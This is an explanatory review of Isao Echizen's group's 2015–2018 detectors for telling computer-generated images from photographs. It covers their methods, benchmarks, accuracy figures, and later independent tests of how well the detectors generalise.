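# Isao Echizen's work on distinguishing computer-generated images from photographs

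## The problem and the first study, based on measured features of faces

Isao Echizen is a computer scientist at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. Between 2015 and 2018, his group published three detectors, programs that classify a picture as coming from a camera or from graphics software. The 2015 detector uses five measurements of a face. The 2017 and 2018 detectors are neural networks, and the group later reused parts of that work in detectors for deepfakes, images or videos created or altered with deep learning.

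Distinguishing computer-generated images from photographs is a problem in digital image forensics, a field mostly concerned with detecting falsified pictures. Here, a photograph is a camera's record of a real scene, and a computer-generated image is one that software renders from 3D models, as in a video game or a film effect. The 2015 study included no images made by generative neural networks, which produce pictures in another way. A detector takes the pixels of a finished image and classifies it as computer-generated or photographic. Researchers usually score detectors by accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy when the two classes are equally large.

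### Why anyone needed a detector

The early motive was legal. In 1996 the US Congress banned images that merely appeared to show minors in sexual conduct, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck the law down. Lyu and Farid (2005) pointed out in *How Realistic is Photorealistic?* that, as a result, a defendant could always claim that an image was computer-generated.

By 2015 the group in Tokyo had other uses in mind. One was face authentication, which uses a person's face in place of a password. Attackers could already reconstruct a 3D face from a single frontal photograph, and a good enough rendering of it might fool the login system, an attack called spoofing. The other was detecting fake pictures of disasters, politicians or business people spreading on social media. Film studios had shown how good the rendering could get. When the actor Paul Walker died during the making of *Fast and Furious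 7*, the production used earlier 3D scans to put his face into the unfinished scenes.

According to the National Institute of Informatics (2025), in a notice of an award to its own staff, few people were working on this threat at the time. Research on fakes concentrated on forged fingerprints, forged veins and printed faces. Echizen and colleagues began a project on fake media in 2016. Meanwhile, the attacks came to require less specialized equipment. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Convolutional Neural Network for Discriminating between Computer-Generated Images and Photographic Images*, compare the Digital Emily project of 2010, which needed sophisticated 3D scanning equipment, with Face2Face in 2016, which needed only ordinary video and ran in real time.

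Rahmouni, Nozick and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Computer Graphics from Natural Images Using Convolution Neural Networks*, cite evidence that people are poor at telling altered pictures from unaltered ones. With today's AI-generated faces, ordinary viewers do about as well as chance, answering correctly 50.7% of the time in an experiment that PsyPost describes.

### The researchers

Echizen came to the subject from industry. According to the profile *Isao Echizen* on researchmap, a Japanese directory of academics, Echizen worked as a research engineer at Hitachi from 1997 to 2007 and received a doctorate from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2003. Echizen's laboratory at NII studies information security and privacy in multimedia.

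The 2015 detector began as an internship project. Huy H. Nguyen graduated from the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City in 2013 with a thesis on detecting computer viruses, and was an intern in Echizen's laboratory from February to August 2015. Nguyen (2025) lists the internship's topic in a curriculum vitae as "image spoofing attack detection". Two of the co-authors were Hoang-Quoc Nguyen-Son, then at the graduate university SOKENDAI, and Thuc D. Nguyen, who had supervised the virus thesis in Vietnam. Huy Nguyen returned in 2016 for a doctorate, advised by Echizen and the speech researcher Junichi Yamagishi, and completed it in 2022.

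Echizen is listed last on all three detector papers, and Nguyen is listed first on those from 2015 and 2018. Nicolas Rahmouni of the École Polytechnique in France is listed first on the 2017 network paper, which he wrote with Yamagishi, Echizen and Vincent Nozick of the Japanese-French Laboratory for Informatics in Tokyo.

### What earlier detectors measured

The 2015 paper followed ten years of hand-designed methods. Lyu and Farid, then at Dartmouth College, used wavelets, which split an image into layers by the size and direction of its details. Photographs tend to consist of large smooth areas with abrupt edges between them, so most wavelet values are near zero and a few are very large. Lyu and Farid summarised this pattern in 216 numbers per image. Half describe the wavelet values themselves, and half describe the error in predicting each value from its neighbours. They trained a classifier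 on most of a collection of 40,000 photographs and 6,000 rendered images. On the rest, it correctly identified about 67% of the rendered images and misclassified about 1% of the photographs.

Another approach uses the faint noise pattern that every digital camera leaves in its pictures. Dehnie, Sencar and Memon (2006), in *Digital Image Forensics for Identifying Computer Generated and Digital Camera Images*, extracted the noise from images with a denoising filter and found that noise from different cameras shares features that noise from rendered images lacks. The Tokyo paper objects that artists now add noise to renderings to make them look real, and that anyone can buy software that strips noise from a photograph. It also argues that wavelet statistics suit general scenes better than faces.

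*Discrimination Between Computer Generated and Natural Human Faces Based on Asymmetry Information* (2012), by Dang-Nguyen, Boato and De Natale of the University of Trento, was the one earlier study specifically about faces. It relies on the fact that 3D artists often model half a face and mirror it, while real faces are never perfectly symmetrical. The program brings the face into a standard shape, removes shadows, and compares the result with its mirror image, once by brightness and once by the direction of edges. If the combined difference is small enough, the program classifies the face as computer-generated. It needs no training, but it works only on faces seen from the front. The Tokyo group wanted a method that would also work when the head was turned.

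### From a face to five numbers

*Discriminating Between Computer-Generated Facial Images and Natural Ones* (2016), by Nguyen, Nguyen-Son and colleagues, describes a method based on two observations about faces, one about edges and one about skin. They presented the method at a Tokyo workshop in October 2015.

The program first finds the face with the Viola-Jones algorithm, a standard face detector, then crops it and resizes it to 250 by 250 pixels. An elliptical mask, 200 pixels wide and 375 high, then removes background and hair. Because the ellipse is taller than the picture, it trims the sides and corners but keeps the middle of the forehead and chin.

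To measure edges, the program next blurs the face slightly to suppress noise and runs Canny edge detection, which marks the places where brightness changes sharply. It then applies a morphological closing, which fills gaps about a pixel or two wide so that nearly touching edges join. Finally, it counts the connected components, which are groups of edge pixels that touch side by side or diagonally. This count is the first feature.

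The authors reasoned that the features of a face run smoothly into one another in photographs, so the edges should link into larger structures. They expected to find more isolated fragments in rendered faces.

The skin measurement uses local entropy, which measures how varied the grey levels are around a pixel. For each pixel, the program takes the surrounding 9 by 9 block, finds the share p of pixels at each grey level, and computes E = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy ranges from zero, when the whole block is one grey level, to about 6.3 bits, when all 81 pixels differ. The program keeps the part of this entropy map that it classifies as skin and slides a 5 by 5 window across it, two pixels at a time. In each window, it replaces values below a small threshold ε with the window's average, then checks whether the remaining variation stays under a limit T. The share of windows that pass measures how consistent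 the skin's texture is. Four different pairs of ε and T give four features.

Here the authors expected real skin to have steadier entropy than rendered skin. They based both expectations on inspecting and measuring sample faces. They did not explain why a renderer would have to break up edges or vary the texture, and that omission matters for what happened later.

The five numbers go into a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the face is rendered. The group also tried support vector machines, which can learn more complicated boundaries, but kept logistic regression because it scored best.

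### The results, and how much 80 images can tell

The test faces came from two sets used by the Trento group. One set holds 40 rendered portraits from CGSociety, a website for digital artists, and 40 photographs. Dang-Nguyen and colleagues describe these renderings as almost undetectable by people. The other set is larger and easier, with 200 faces from the football game *Pro Evolution Soccer 2012* and 200 photographs of real footballers.

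Accuracy was 91.23% on the football faces. For the difficult portraits, the paper reports 71.25% in its introduction and 71.75% in its results. With 80 images, 71.25% is exactly 57 correct answers, while 71.75% would be 57.4. The higher figure is either an average over several runs or a mistake.

The half-point is small compared with the sampling error. If the detector got 57 of 80 right, the standard error is √(0.7125 × 0.2875 / 80), or about 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 81%. The detector was therefore very probably better than guessing on good renderings, but nobody could tell from this test whether its accuracy was close to 60% or 80%. The interval also assumes that all 80 faces were test images. The paper mentions training data but doesn't give the size of the split, and a smaller test set would widen the interval.

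Nguyen and colleagues also claimed to beat the existing methods, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the portraits, the symmetry method alone had scored 67.5%, or 54 out of 80, and the new method got three more faces right. On the football set, symmetry had scored 89.25%, about eight fewer faces out of 400 than the new method. That figure also falls within the 95% interval around the new result (roughly 88% to 94%). Comparing which faces each method got wrong might settle the matter, but this can't be done from the published totals. The new method does work on a wider range of images, since it does not need a frontal view.

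Edges alone worked well on the portraits, while entropy alone did better on the football faces. Echizen and his colleagues attributed entropy's poor results on the portraits to the quality of the renderings, whose skin was very close to human skin. They also acknowledged that the edge measure depended on resolution, since a sharper image yields more edges than a blurry copy of the same face. Some of the football faces were very small, including one of only 45 by 45 pixels that the program enlarged to 250 by 250.

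That last point deserves more suspicion than it gets in the paper. The rendered footballers came from a single collection of game faces and the real ones from assorted websites. If the two groups differed in sharpness or compression, a detector that counts edges could score well by picking up that difference instead of the effects of rendering. The tuning has a similar problem, because the group chose its edge threshold on training faces from the same two sets. The chosen value, 0.01, was also the lowest the group tried, so the best value may be lower still.

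### The same detector on other faces

The 2015 paper does not test generalisation, which is a detector's ability to handle kinds of images that were absent from its training data. Nguyen later trained several detectors, including the one from 2015, on one collection of faces and tested them on others. The results are in an appendix to Nguyen's doctoral thesis, *Improving Security in Facial Biometrics* (2022).

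| Training faces | Test faces | Accuracy | Rendered faces caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trento sets, combined | Trento sets, combined | 83.54% | 87.08% |
| Trento sets, combined | Basel renderings and Caltech photographs (270 each) | 17.78% | 0% |
| Trento sets, combined | MIT renderings and celebrity photographs (3,236 each) | 32.31% | 0.49% |
| Basel renderings and Caltech photographs | MIT renderings and celebrity photographs | 96.72% | 99.20% |

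The middle two rows are far worse than guessing. Nguyen attributes this to over-fitting. By his account, the detector had learned from the Trento faces that fine texture means a rendered face, and the renderings in the new collections had no fine texture, so it classified nearly everything as natural. This explains the missed renderings but not the whole score. A detector that called every face natural would score 50% here, so to score 17.78% this one must also have classified 174 of the 270 Caltech photographs as rendered.

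The bottom row is the most informative. Trained on the Basel and Caltech faces, a detector using the same five measurements reached 96.72% on a collection not used in training, though it now treated *low* texture as the sign of a rendered face, the opposite of before. The measurements do detect a real difference, but that difference depends on who made the renderings and how. The 2015 expectation about steady skin reflected the Trento pictures, where the artists had put in a great deal of surface detail.

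At the end of the 2015 paper, Nguyen and colleagues suggested setting the thresholds automatically and trying deep learning in place of logistic regression. Changing only the classifier would have kept the five measurements, and a stronger classifier trained on the same few hundred faces could easily have learned the same local rule. Two years later, Rahmouni and colleagues argued that filters designed by hand are unlikely to be the best ones, and had a neural network learn the filters as well as the classifier from the images.

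## Two neural networks tested on game screenshots and photographs

The two networks that followed the 2015 detector classify pictures of any scene, not only faces. The group tested both on the same collection of images, which it had assembled for the 2017 network. Until then, most researchers had used a 2004 collection from Columbia University, but Rahmouni and colleagues thought its renderings were too old to compare with current graphics.

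### The benchmark

Half of the collection is 1,800 screenshots from five video games: *Grand Theft Auto 5*, *Uncharted 4*, *The Witcher 3*, *Battlefield Bad Company 2* and *Battlefield 4*. They came from the Level-Design Reference Database, a website with more than 60,000 screenshots. Rahmouni and colleagues judged only these five games photorealistic enough. They cropped out the life bars, mini-maps and dialogue, which would have revealed that the images came from games.

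The other half is 1,800 photographs from RAISE, a collection intended for testing forgery detectors. According to the University of Trento's *Introducing RAISE dataset*, RAISE holds 8,156 unprocessed images, which four photographers took with three cameras in over 80 places in Europe between 2011 and 2014. The group picked its photographs at random and saved them as JPEG files at 95% quality, according to its code documentation, which is reproduced in the *cgvsphoto* entry on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

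The group put 70% of the images in each class into a training set, 20% into a test set and 10% into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a network. The three sets held 2,520, 720 and 360 images. The group also cut out patches of 100 by 100 pixels at random, using 40,000 for training, 2,000 for testing and 1,000 for validation. It kept only the green channel of each image, so the 2017 network had no colour differences to learn from.

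### The 2017 network

The detector is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a model that passes small learned filters over an image and classifies the image from their outputs. Each filter is a 3 by 3 grid of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the grid by the weights and adds the products. The sums form a filtered image. The first layer has 32 filters and the second has 64. After each layer, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero.

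Training adjusts the weights to reduce classification errors. Some of the learned filters were familiar, such as one that roughly subtracts each pixel from its horizontal neighbour. Others mixed several diagonal patterns, and Rahmouni and colleagues doubted that anyone would have thought of them. They kept the network shallow so that it would work on fine detail and not on the content of the scene. Adding a third layer raised the training time from 26 hours to 36 without improving the validation accuracy.

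The 2017 network then uses statistical pooling, which reduces each of the 64 final filtered images to its mean, variance, maximum and minimum, giving 64 × 4 = 256 numbers. An ordinary CNN instead keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a filtered image, which roughly preserves where things are, but the position of a trace hardly matters for this task. Error corrections can pass backwards through all four statistics, so training adjusts the filters and the classifier together.

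Rahmouni and colleagues also tried histograms with 11 bins per filtered image, which produced 704 numbers. Accuracy on patches was lower, at 82.7% compared with 84.8%, which they attributed to a shortage of training examples.

The classifier is a multilayer perceptron, a small, fully connected network with 1,024 units in its hidden layer. It outputs the probability p that a patch is computer-generated. Replacing it with a support vector machine cut the accuracy on patches to 79.7%, and a linear discriminant cut it to 79.2%. The comparison slightly favours the perceptron, though, because the group had trained the filters with the perceptron attached and then left them fixed.

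To classify a whole image, the program cuts it into patches and adds up their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that a patch is computer-generated. The log-odds are positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. If the total is positive, the program classifies the image as computer-generated.

For comparison, the group ran a 2011 method by Ruoyu Wu, Xiaolong Li and Bin Yang, which builds histograms of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It reached 75.0% on patches, against 84.8% for the network. On full images it reached 88.5% and the network 93.2%, or about 637 and 671 correct out of 720. If one treats the two full-image scores as independent, the gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and is much stronger evidence than the three extra faces of 2015.

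Combining patches to classify whole images improved accuracy much less than it would have if the patch errors were independent. On images cropped to 650 by 650 pixels, each of which holds 36 patches, the network scored 94.4%. If every patch had an independent 15% chance of error, a majority of the 36 would be wrong less than once in a million images, but the actual error rate was 5.6%. The mistakes must therefore cluster, with most of the patches in certain pictures resembling the wrong class. Adding more patches doesn't fix this, and the network scored slightly lower on the full-size images, which have many more patches, than on the crops.

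### The 2018 modular network

Nguyen, with Ngoc-Dung T. Tieu, Nguyen-Son, Nozick, Yamagishi and Echizen, had a different concern. CNNs need large and varied training sets, and 3,600 pictures from five games and one photo collection are not very varied. They therefore took most of their network from one that someone else had already trained.

The borrowed part is VGG-19, a CNN that researchers at the University of Oxford trained to recognise objects. Its convolutional layers form five blocks. The early blocks respond mostly to fine local patterns, and the later ones increasingly to objects. The group froze VGG-19, so training on the benchmark did not change its weights. The group took the output of the last convolutional layer in each of the first three blocks, before the ReLU step, which would have set negative values to zero.

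To choose the number of blocks, the group tried one to five and measured accuracy on patches:

| Blocks of VGG-19 used | Accuracy on patches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% |
| 1–2 | 97.6% |
| 1–3 | 97.7% |
| 1–4 | 96.5% |
| 1–5 | 96.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues had expected the later blocks to be of little use, since knowing that a picture contains a car doesn't settle whether the car is real. They took the decline after the third block as confirmation that information about objects interferes with the classification. That is plausible, but each extra block also adds weights to train and numbers to classify, so over-fitting could produce the same decline. The evidence for the third block is weak anyway, because the difference between 97.6% and 97.7% would be only two patches even on all 2,000 test patches.

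VGG-19's outputs were meant for recognising objects, so the next module adapts them for distinguishing computer-generated images from photographs. Each of the three outputs goes into its own transformer, which is unrelated to the transformer architecture in language models. Each transformer has two convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters and produces 64 filtered images. The group trained the transformers on the benchmark and kept them shallow, again to stop them from learning about objects.

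Statistical pooling follows, as in 2017, but with only two statistics. For a filtered image of height H and width W with values x, these are:

- mean: μ = (1 / HW) Σ x
- variance: σ² = (1 / (HW − 1)) Σ (x − μ)²

Three transformers with 64 filtered images each and two statistics per image give 3 × 64 × 2 = 384 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the maximum and minimum to save computation, because they assumed these were unnecessary. They report no test of that assumption.

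The last module is the classifier, which can be replaced, and the word "modular" in the paper's title refers partly to this. The group first trained a perceptron together with the transformers. It then fixed the transformers and fitted a support vector machine and a linear discriminant to the same 384 numbers. The linear discriminant finds the weighted sum that best separates the two classes. It usually beat the support vector machine during validation, so only the discriminant and the perceptron went on to the main tests. They performed almost equally on unaltered high-resolution images. With 100-pixel patches, the perceptron classified 96.55% of patches correctly and the discriminant 96.40%, and both scored 99.86% on full images.

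The group also tried larger patches of 256 by 256 pixels, which raised the modular network's accuracy on patches to 98.70%. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the 2017 network for comparison, and the larger patches raised its accuracy from 86.10% to 93.95%. Patch size alone therefore explains a good part of the gap between the 2017 paper's results and the best ones of 2018. The modular network still led by about ten percentage points on small patches and nearly five on large ones.

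### Two ways to combine patches

The modular network also classifies whole images differently from the 2017 method, which summed the patches' log-odds. It averages the patch probabilities and labels the image computer-generated if the mean is above 0.5. The two rules usually, but not always, give the same result.

Suppose an image has four patches with probabilities 0.001, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 of being computer-generated. The mean is about 0.53, so the 2018 rule labels the image computer-generated. In natural logarithms, the log-odds are −6.91 for the first patch and 0.85 for each of the others. They add up to about −4.4, so the 2017 rule labels the same image a photograph with fairly high confidence.

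Which answer is better depends on how reliable the 0.001 is. Adding log-odds is the correct way to combine evidence when the probabilities are accurate and the patches are independent. But the clustered errors of the 2017 network show that patches from one picture are far from independent, so adding their log-odds gives a probability much too close to 0 or 1. With averaging, no patch among four can change the result by more than a quarter, but a patch with strong and correct evidence counts for little more than one with weak evidence.

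Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 paper compares the two rules on the same patches, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms says the log-odds rule is generally better than a simple majority vote, but gives no figures. The group still used averaging in its next detector, described in *Use of a Capsule Network to Detect Fake Images and Videos* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen, 2019).

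Averaging also limits the error when only some patches are classified. A photograph of 4,900 by 3,200 pixels contains 49 × 32 = 1,568 patches of the small size, and classifying all of them is slow, so Nguyen and colleagues picked some at random and averaged their probabilities. Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, the mean of 50 random patches has a standard error of at most 0.5 / √50, or about 0.07, however large the image is. Log-odds are unbounded, so a few extreme patches can greatly change the result from a small sample.

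All three runs with random samples of 50 patches scored 99.86%, the same as using every patch. On a large photograph, using 50 patches takes about one thirtieth of the work. The saving is smaller for a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which has at most 190 patches. With ten small patches, the perceptron's score varied between 99.31% and 99.86%.

### What "up to 100%" amounts to

The abstract of the 2018 paper reports an accuracy of "up to 100%". That figure comes from one configuration, the perceptron with ten randomly chosen 256-pixel patches per image. The group ran it three times and got 100%, 99.72% and 100%. With 25 patches per image, or with all of them, the perceptron scored 99.86%.

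On 720 test images, an accuracy of 99.86% means one error and 99.72% means two. The perfect runs therefore differ from the ordinary result by one image, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to samples that happened to miss some confusing areas. There were many chances for this to happen, since six sample sizes, two classifiers and three runs of each produced 36 scores, two of which were perfect. "About one error in 720" would have been a fairer summary, and it is still a very good result on this benchmark.

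In *Distinguishing Computer-generated Graphics from Natural Images Based on Sensor Pattern Noise*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2018) used the same 3,600 images but made their own split, with 1,600 for testing. They first applied fixed filters that suppress picture content and leave mainly fine noise, including the camera sensor's noise pattern. Their network also classified every full image correctly. Without the filters, its accuracy was about 93%, close to that of the 2017 network. The noise apparently contains nearly all the information needed to separate these two classes.

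### One network, several scores

The modular network's improvement over its predecessor is harder to determine because the 2017 network's score varies between papers. Nguyen and colleagues got 96.94% on full images when they retrained it, compared with 93.2% in the original paper. A few months later, *Capsule-Forensics* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen, 2018), which describes the group's next detector, listed the 2017 network at 99.30%.

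| Network and test | Patches | Full images | Errors in 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network, original paper | 84.8% | 93.2% | about 49 |
| 2017 network, as retrained for the modular paper | 86.10% | 96.94% | 22 |
| The same, with 256-pixel patches | 93.95% | 98.75% | 9 |
| 2017 network, as listed in the capsule paper | 89.76% | 99.30% | about 5 |
| Modular network, 100-pixel patches | 96.55% | 99.86% | 1 |

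The capsule paper gives no reason for the change, which alters the conclusion. The new network made 21 fewer errors on full images than the old one by the modular paper's figures, but only about four fewer by the later figures. With so few errors on either side, a difference of four is a weak basis for ranking the networks. The new network's lead on single patches, 96.55% against 89.76%, is large enough to trust.

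### What else separates the two classes

All of these scores measure how well a program separates screenshots of five games from one photo collection. This is not quite the same as separating computer-generated images from photographs, because the screenshots and photos also differ in other ways.

The photographs all come from three Nikon models, and the group converted them all from raw files in the same way. The group got the screenshots as JPEG files from a website. The photographs are much bigger, at around 4,900 by 3,200 pixels. Nguyen and colleagues give the size of the screenshots as about 1,920 by 1,080, while Yao and colleagues say they were 1,280 by 650 after cropping. At either size, a 100-pixel patch covers a much smaller part of the scene in a typical photograph than in a screenshot, so detail in the photograph's patch will tend to look larger and smoother. A network could score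 very well by learning that difference, or the marks of Nikon sensors and of different JPEG histories, without learning anything about how graphics software draws a picture.

Neither paper rules this out. The group split the collection by image and describes no test that held back an entire game or camera, so the test images came from the same sources as the training images. When the group later shrank the pictures, both networks' accuracy fell to near chance. This could happen if the networks relied on scale or sensor noise, but also if they relied on traces of rendering fine enough for shrinking to erase.

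Quan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Between Natural and Computer-Generated Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, warned that benchmarks like this one, with photographs from only one or two cameras, are easier than the mixtures an investigator meets in practice. For their own network they used the old Columbia collection, in which some of the photographs came from Google Image Search and the renderings came from 40 websites. Its graphics were dated, but no collection at the time had both new graphics and many sources. Their results show that a CNN can evidently learn something about rendering, at least from varied data. When they mapped which pixels influenced the network's classification of a few sample patches, the important ones included unnatural highlights on skin and an overly sharp shadow under a car.

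For *Joint Learning of Deep Texture and High-Frequency Features for Computer-Generated Image Detection* (2022), Xu, Jia and colleagues retrained several detectors with their own split of the images. The 2017 network reached 93.72% on the game benchmark but only 75.88% on a collection of 9,700 pictures from assorted internet sources, even though it had trained on pictures from that collection. The histogram method of Wu, Li and Yang scored 82.42% there, so the 2017 network's main claim, that it outperforms hand-designed filters, did not hold on more varied pictures. The failure was specific to this network and not common to all CNNs, since the CNN by Quan and colleagues scored 93.02% on the same collection. Xu and colleagues did not include the modular network, whose designers had hoped that VGG-19's broad training would help with varied pictures.

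The benchmark also contains no faces made by generative adversarial networks, which Nguyen and colleagues warn about in their introduction. These networks learn to produce pictures that fool a second network, and by 2018 they could make realistic faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Such faces may not contain the same traces as a game engine's pictures, so the detector's 99.86% accuracy on game screenshots is not an estimate of how many AI-generated faces it would catch.

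## Tests on shrunken, spliced, altered and unfamiliar images

The near-perfect scores on the game benchmark came from full-size images, but pictures that circulate online rarely stay at full size. Nguyen and colleagues noted that many videos on YouTube, Facebook and Vimeo were only 360 pixels high (360p). An attacker could also shrink a rendered image to make it harder to detect. Nguyen's team therefore retested both networks on shrunken copies of the benchmark images.

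### Shrinking the images to 360p

The group shrank the images with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby original ones. It first tested the networks trained only on full-size images. It then retrained them on a mix of 100-pixel patches from the full-size and shrunken versions and repeated the test.

| Network | Training patches | Shrunken images | Full-size images |
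|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | Full-size only | 50.97% | 96.94% |
| Modular, perceptron | Full-size only | 51.81% | 99.86% |
| Modular, linear discriminant | Full-size only | 51.53% | 99.86% |
| 2017 network | Both sizes | 79.72% | 95.00% |
| Modular, perceptron | Both sizes | 96.67% | 97.64% |
| Modular, linear discriminant | Both sizes | 97.92% | 98.89% |

Without retraining, no network did measurably better than guessing on the shrunken images. The best score, 51.81%, is 373 correct out of 720, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

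The small filters are the likely reason. Both networks begin with filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so everything they compute starts from the relations between neighbouring pixels. When a photograph 3,200 pixels high shrinks to 360, neighbouring pixels in the copy come from points about nine pixels apart in the original, or three pixels apart for a screenshot 1,080 pixels high. The patterns the networks had learned between immediate neighbours, whether from sensor noise or rendering, no longer applied.

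The modular network failed as badly as the older one, even though its VGG-19 layers had been trained on a much more varied collection. But retraining restored most of the accuracy without changing those layers, so their outputs must have contained enough information about the shrunken images. The weak parts were the transformers and the classifier, which had been trained only on full-size patches.

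Retraining made the modular network slightly less accurate on large images. Its errors on the 720 full-size images rose from one to eight with the linear discriminant, and from one to 17 with the perceptron. The 2017 network went from 22 errors to 36, and it improved much less on the shrunken images, where it still got 146 wrong.

The shrunken benchmark is fairer than the original in one respect. All the images now have the same height, so the networks can no longer use the difference in scale between photographs and screenshots. But resizing shrank the photographs about three times as much as the screenshots, which could make the photographs look sharper or cleaner. The images also still came from the same five games and three cameras. The 97.92% shows that something visible at 360p separates the two classes, but it may not be a trace of rendering.

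The group also did not test the retrained networks at a third size, such as 720p. The experiment shows that a detector can learn two resolutions if it trains on both, but a detector that could handle resolutions it had never seen would be more useful to an investigator.

The group's follow-up, *A Method for Identifying Origin of Digital Images* (2019), reports useful clues in an image's middle frequencies as well as in the high ones, which hold the finest detail. Shrinking an image destroys the finest detail first, so this result is consistent with the recovery after retraining.

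Resizing affected Quan and colleagues' network much less. They scaled every image to 512 pixels on its shorter side before training, so the network could not learn to rely on the original fine detail. When they shrank test images to 300 pixels and enlarged them again, its accuracy on patches fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 points for a hand-designed method based on differences between neighbouring pixels. This was a milder test than a ninefold reduction, but it suggests that the Tokyo networks' fragility came from how they were trained and not from CNNs in general.

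### Graphics pasted into photographs

A forger may also paste a rendered object into a real photograph, a technique forensic researchers call splicing. Averaging the patch probabilities over the whole image would miss most such cases. A picture of 1,800 by 1,200 pixels holds 216 small patches. If 20 of them show the pasted object, and the network classifies every patch correctly and with full confidence, the mean probability that the picture is computer-generated is 20/216, or about 0.09, so the program would label it a photograph.

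For splicing, Nguyen and colleagues instead drew a map, with red for areas that looked computer-generated and blue for areas that looked photographic. Dividing the image into separate patches gives a map of coarse squares. If the patches overlap, the program averages the probabilities of all the patches that include each area, which takes more computation but produces a smoother map.

The evidence is three example pictures. The modular network found roughly where the splices were in these, with imperfect outlines and a few small false alarms. The 2017 network missed the splice in the first picture and produced a confused map of the second. There is no accuracy figure, and three pictures are too few to calculate a meaningful one.

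A larger test would matter because the modular network's false alarms could look just like a pasted object if they cluster, as the 2017 network's errors did. The modular network misclassified 3.45% of the benchmark's small patches, which would be about seven errors in a picture with 216 patches.

In separate work, the group showed that an attacker could alter rendered faces to mislead such detectors. Nguyen and colleagues said their next priority was defending machine-learning detectors against attacks.

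### What other researchers found

Quan and colleagues ran the 2017 network's published code on four datasets: the game benchmark and three combinations of images from the Columbia collection. Their own network did better on all four, even though it used smaller patches (60 by 60 pixels rather than 100 by 100). Training the 2017 network on more patches did not consistently improve its results. Quan and colleagues suggested that, with only three layers, it had too few parameters to benefit.

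This advantage did not reappear on the game benchmark four years later. Xu and colleagues got 93.54% for the network by Quan and colleagues and 93.72% for the 2017 network, a difference of less than one image in a test set of about 360.

The same detector can also score very differently in different laboratories. The network by Quan's team had scored 93.02% on DSTok, the collection of internet pictures. Xi, Lin and Luo (2022), in *Dual Stream Computer-Generated Image Detection Network Based On Channel Joint And Softpool*, reported 85.3% for it on the same collection, using a different split of the data and only the centre of each image. A gap of two or three points in such comparisons is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

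The gaps on unfamiliar images are much larger. Xu and colleagues assembled KGRA, a collection of 6,100 photographs, nearly all from RAISE, and 6,100 rendered images, including screenshots from games such as *Forza Horizon* and *Red Dead Redemption*. They trained each detector on KGRA and tested it on images from other sources, including StyleGAN2, a generative network that produced pictures of cars, cats, churches and horses.

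| Test images, after training on KGRA | 2017 network | Quan and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGRA | 88.50% | 94.33% | 97.42% |
| DSTok | 58.37% | 70.23% | 87.64% |
| StyleGAN2 images and photographs | 42.68% | 61.43% | 67.38% |

The 2017 network scored 58.37% on internet pictures it had not trained on, which is close to useless. The test set-up may be partly responsible. Xu and colleagues rescaled the KGRA images to 256 by 256 pixels before classifying them. If they also did this for the 2017 network, they removed much of the detail it depends on, as happened in the 360p test.

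In the bottom row's test, the 2017 network recognised only 39.47% of the AI-generated images and 45.89% of the photographs, compared with 87.82% of the photographs in KGRA. The photographs in this test must also have differed from the training photographs, so the 42.68% accuracy reflects difficulty with both kinds of image. Training on StyleGAN2 images raised the network's accuracy to 78.47%.

Compression and noise also lowered the network's accuracy. On the game benchmark, it fell from 93.72% to 86.62% with JPEG compression at 95% quality, to 82.37% at 75% quality, and to 73.40% with the stronger of two levels of random noise. These figures are only a rough guide, because the description of the test doesn't match the results. Xu and colleagues write that they altered only the rendered images, yet the share of photographs classified correctly also fell, from 93.96% to 82.12% at the lowest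 JPEG quality. That could not happen if both the photographs and the network had stayed the same.

Independent tests of the 2018 network are harder to find. Xi and colleagues describe both Tokyo networks but tested neither. The closest substitute is a later network by Yao and others, which also processes the outputs of the first three blocks of VGG-19 in three parallel streams. It adds attention modules, which give more weight to the more informative parts. Xi and colleagues measured its accuracy at 92.1% on DSTok and 93.5% on a second varied collection.

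Xu and colleagues appear to have tested the same design, although they describe it as using VGG-16, a slightly smaller VGG network. It scored 81.36% on DSTok after training on KGRA, 23 points above the 2017 network. This somewhat supports the idea that VGG's broad training helps with unfamiliar pictures, but the attention modules, which the modular network lacks, may account for part of the gain.

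### How well detectors do the task now

All of those scores date from 2022 or earlier, before the current generation of AI image generators. An investigator today has to consider whether a picture came from a camera, graphics software or a generative model.

The Tokyo group had already tried this in its 2019 follow-up, *A Method for Identifying Origin of Digital Images*, which reports 95.21% accuracy with three classes, where guessing would give about 33%. The image generators of that time are long out of date. *Swin Transformer for Robust Differentiation of Real and Synthetic Images* (2024) describes a later detector that reached 87–91% accuracy at separating photographs from both rendered graphics and images made by generative adversarial networks.

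A more recent joint test produced better results, but it was an easy one. Mehta, Sagar and Kumari (2025), in *Swin Transformer for Robust CGI Images Detection*, reported accuracies of 97–99% on photographs, AI-generated images from a collection called CiFAKE, and rendered images from two others, one of them Columbia's. Dead links and corrupted files left them with only 43 of Columbia's 800 renderings, so they enlarged the set with altered copies. When they combined the three collections, they used the mixture for both training and testing, so the result does not show how accurate the detector would be on a fourth collection. They also put rendered and AI-generated images into a single class.

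Images from unfamiliar sources remain the main difficulty. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving the Generalization and Robustness of Computer-Generated Image Detection* that ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that separates computer-generated images from photographs in its training data, including features specific to that data.

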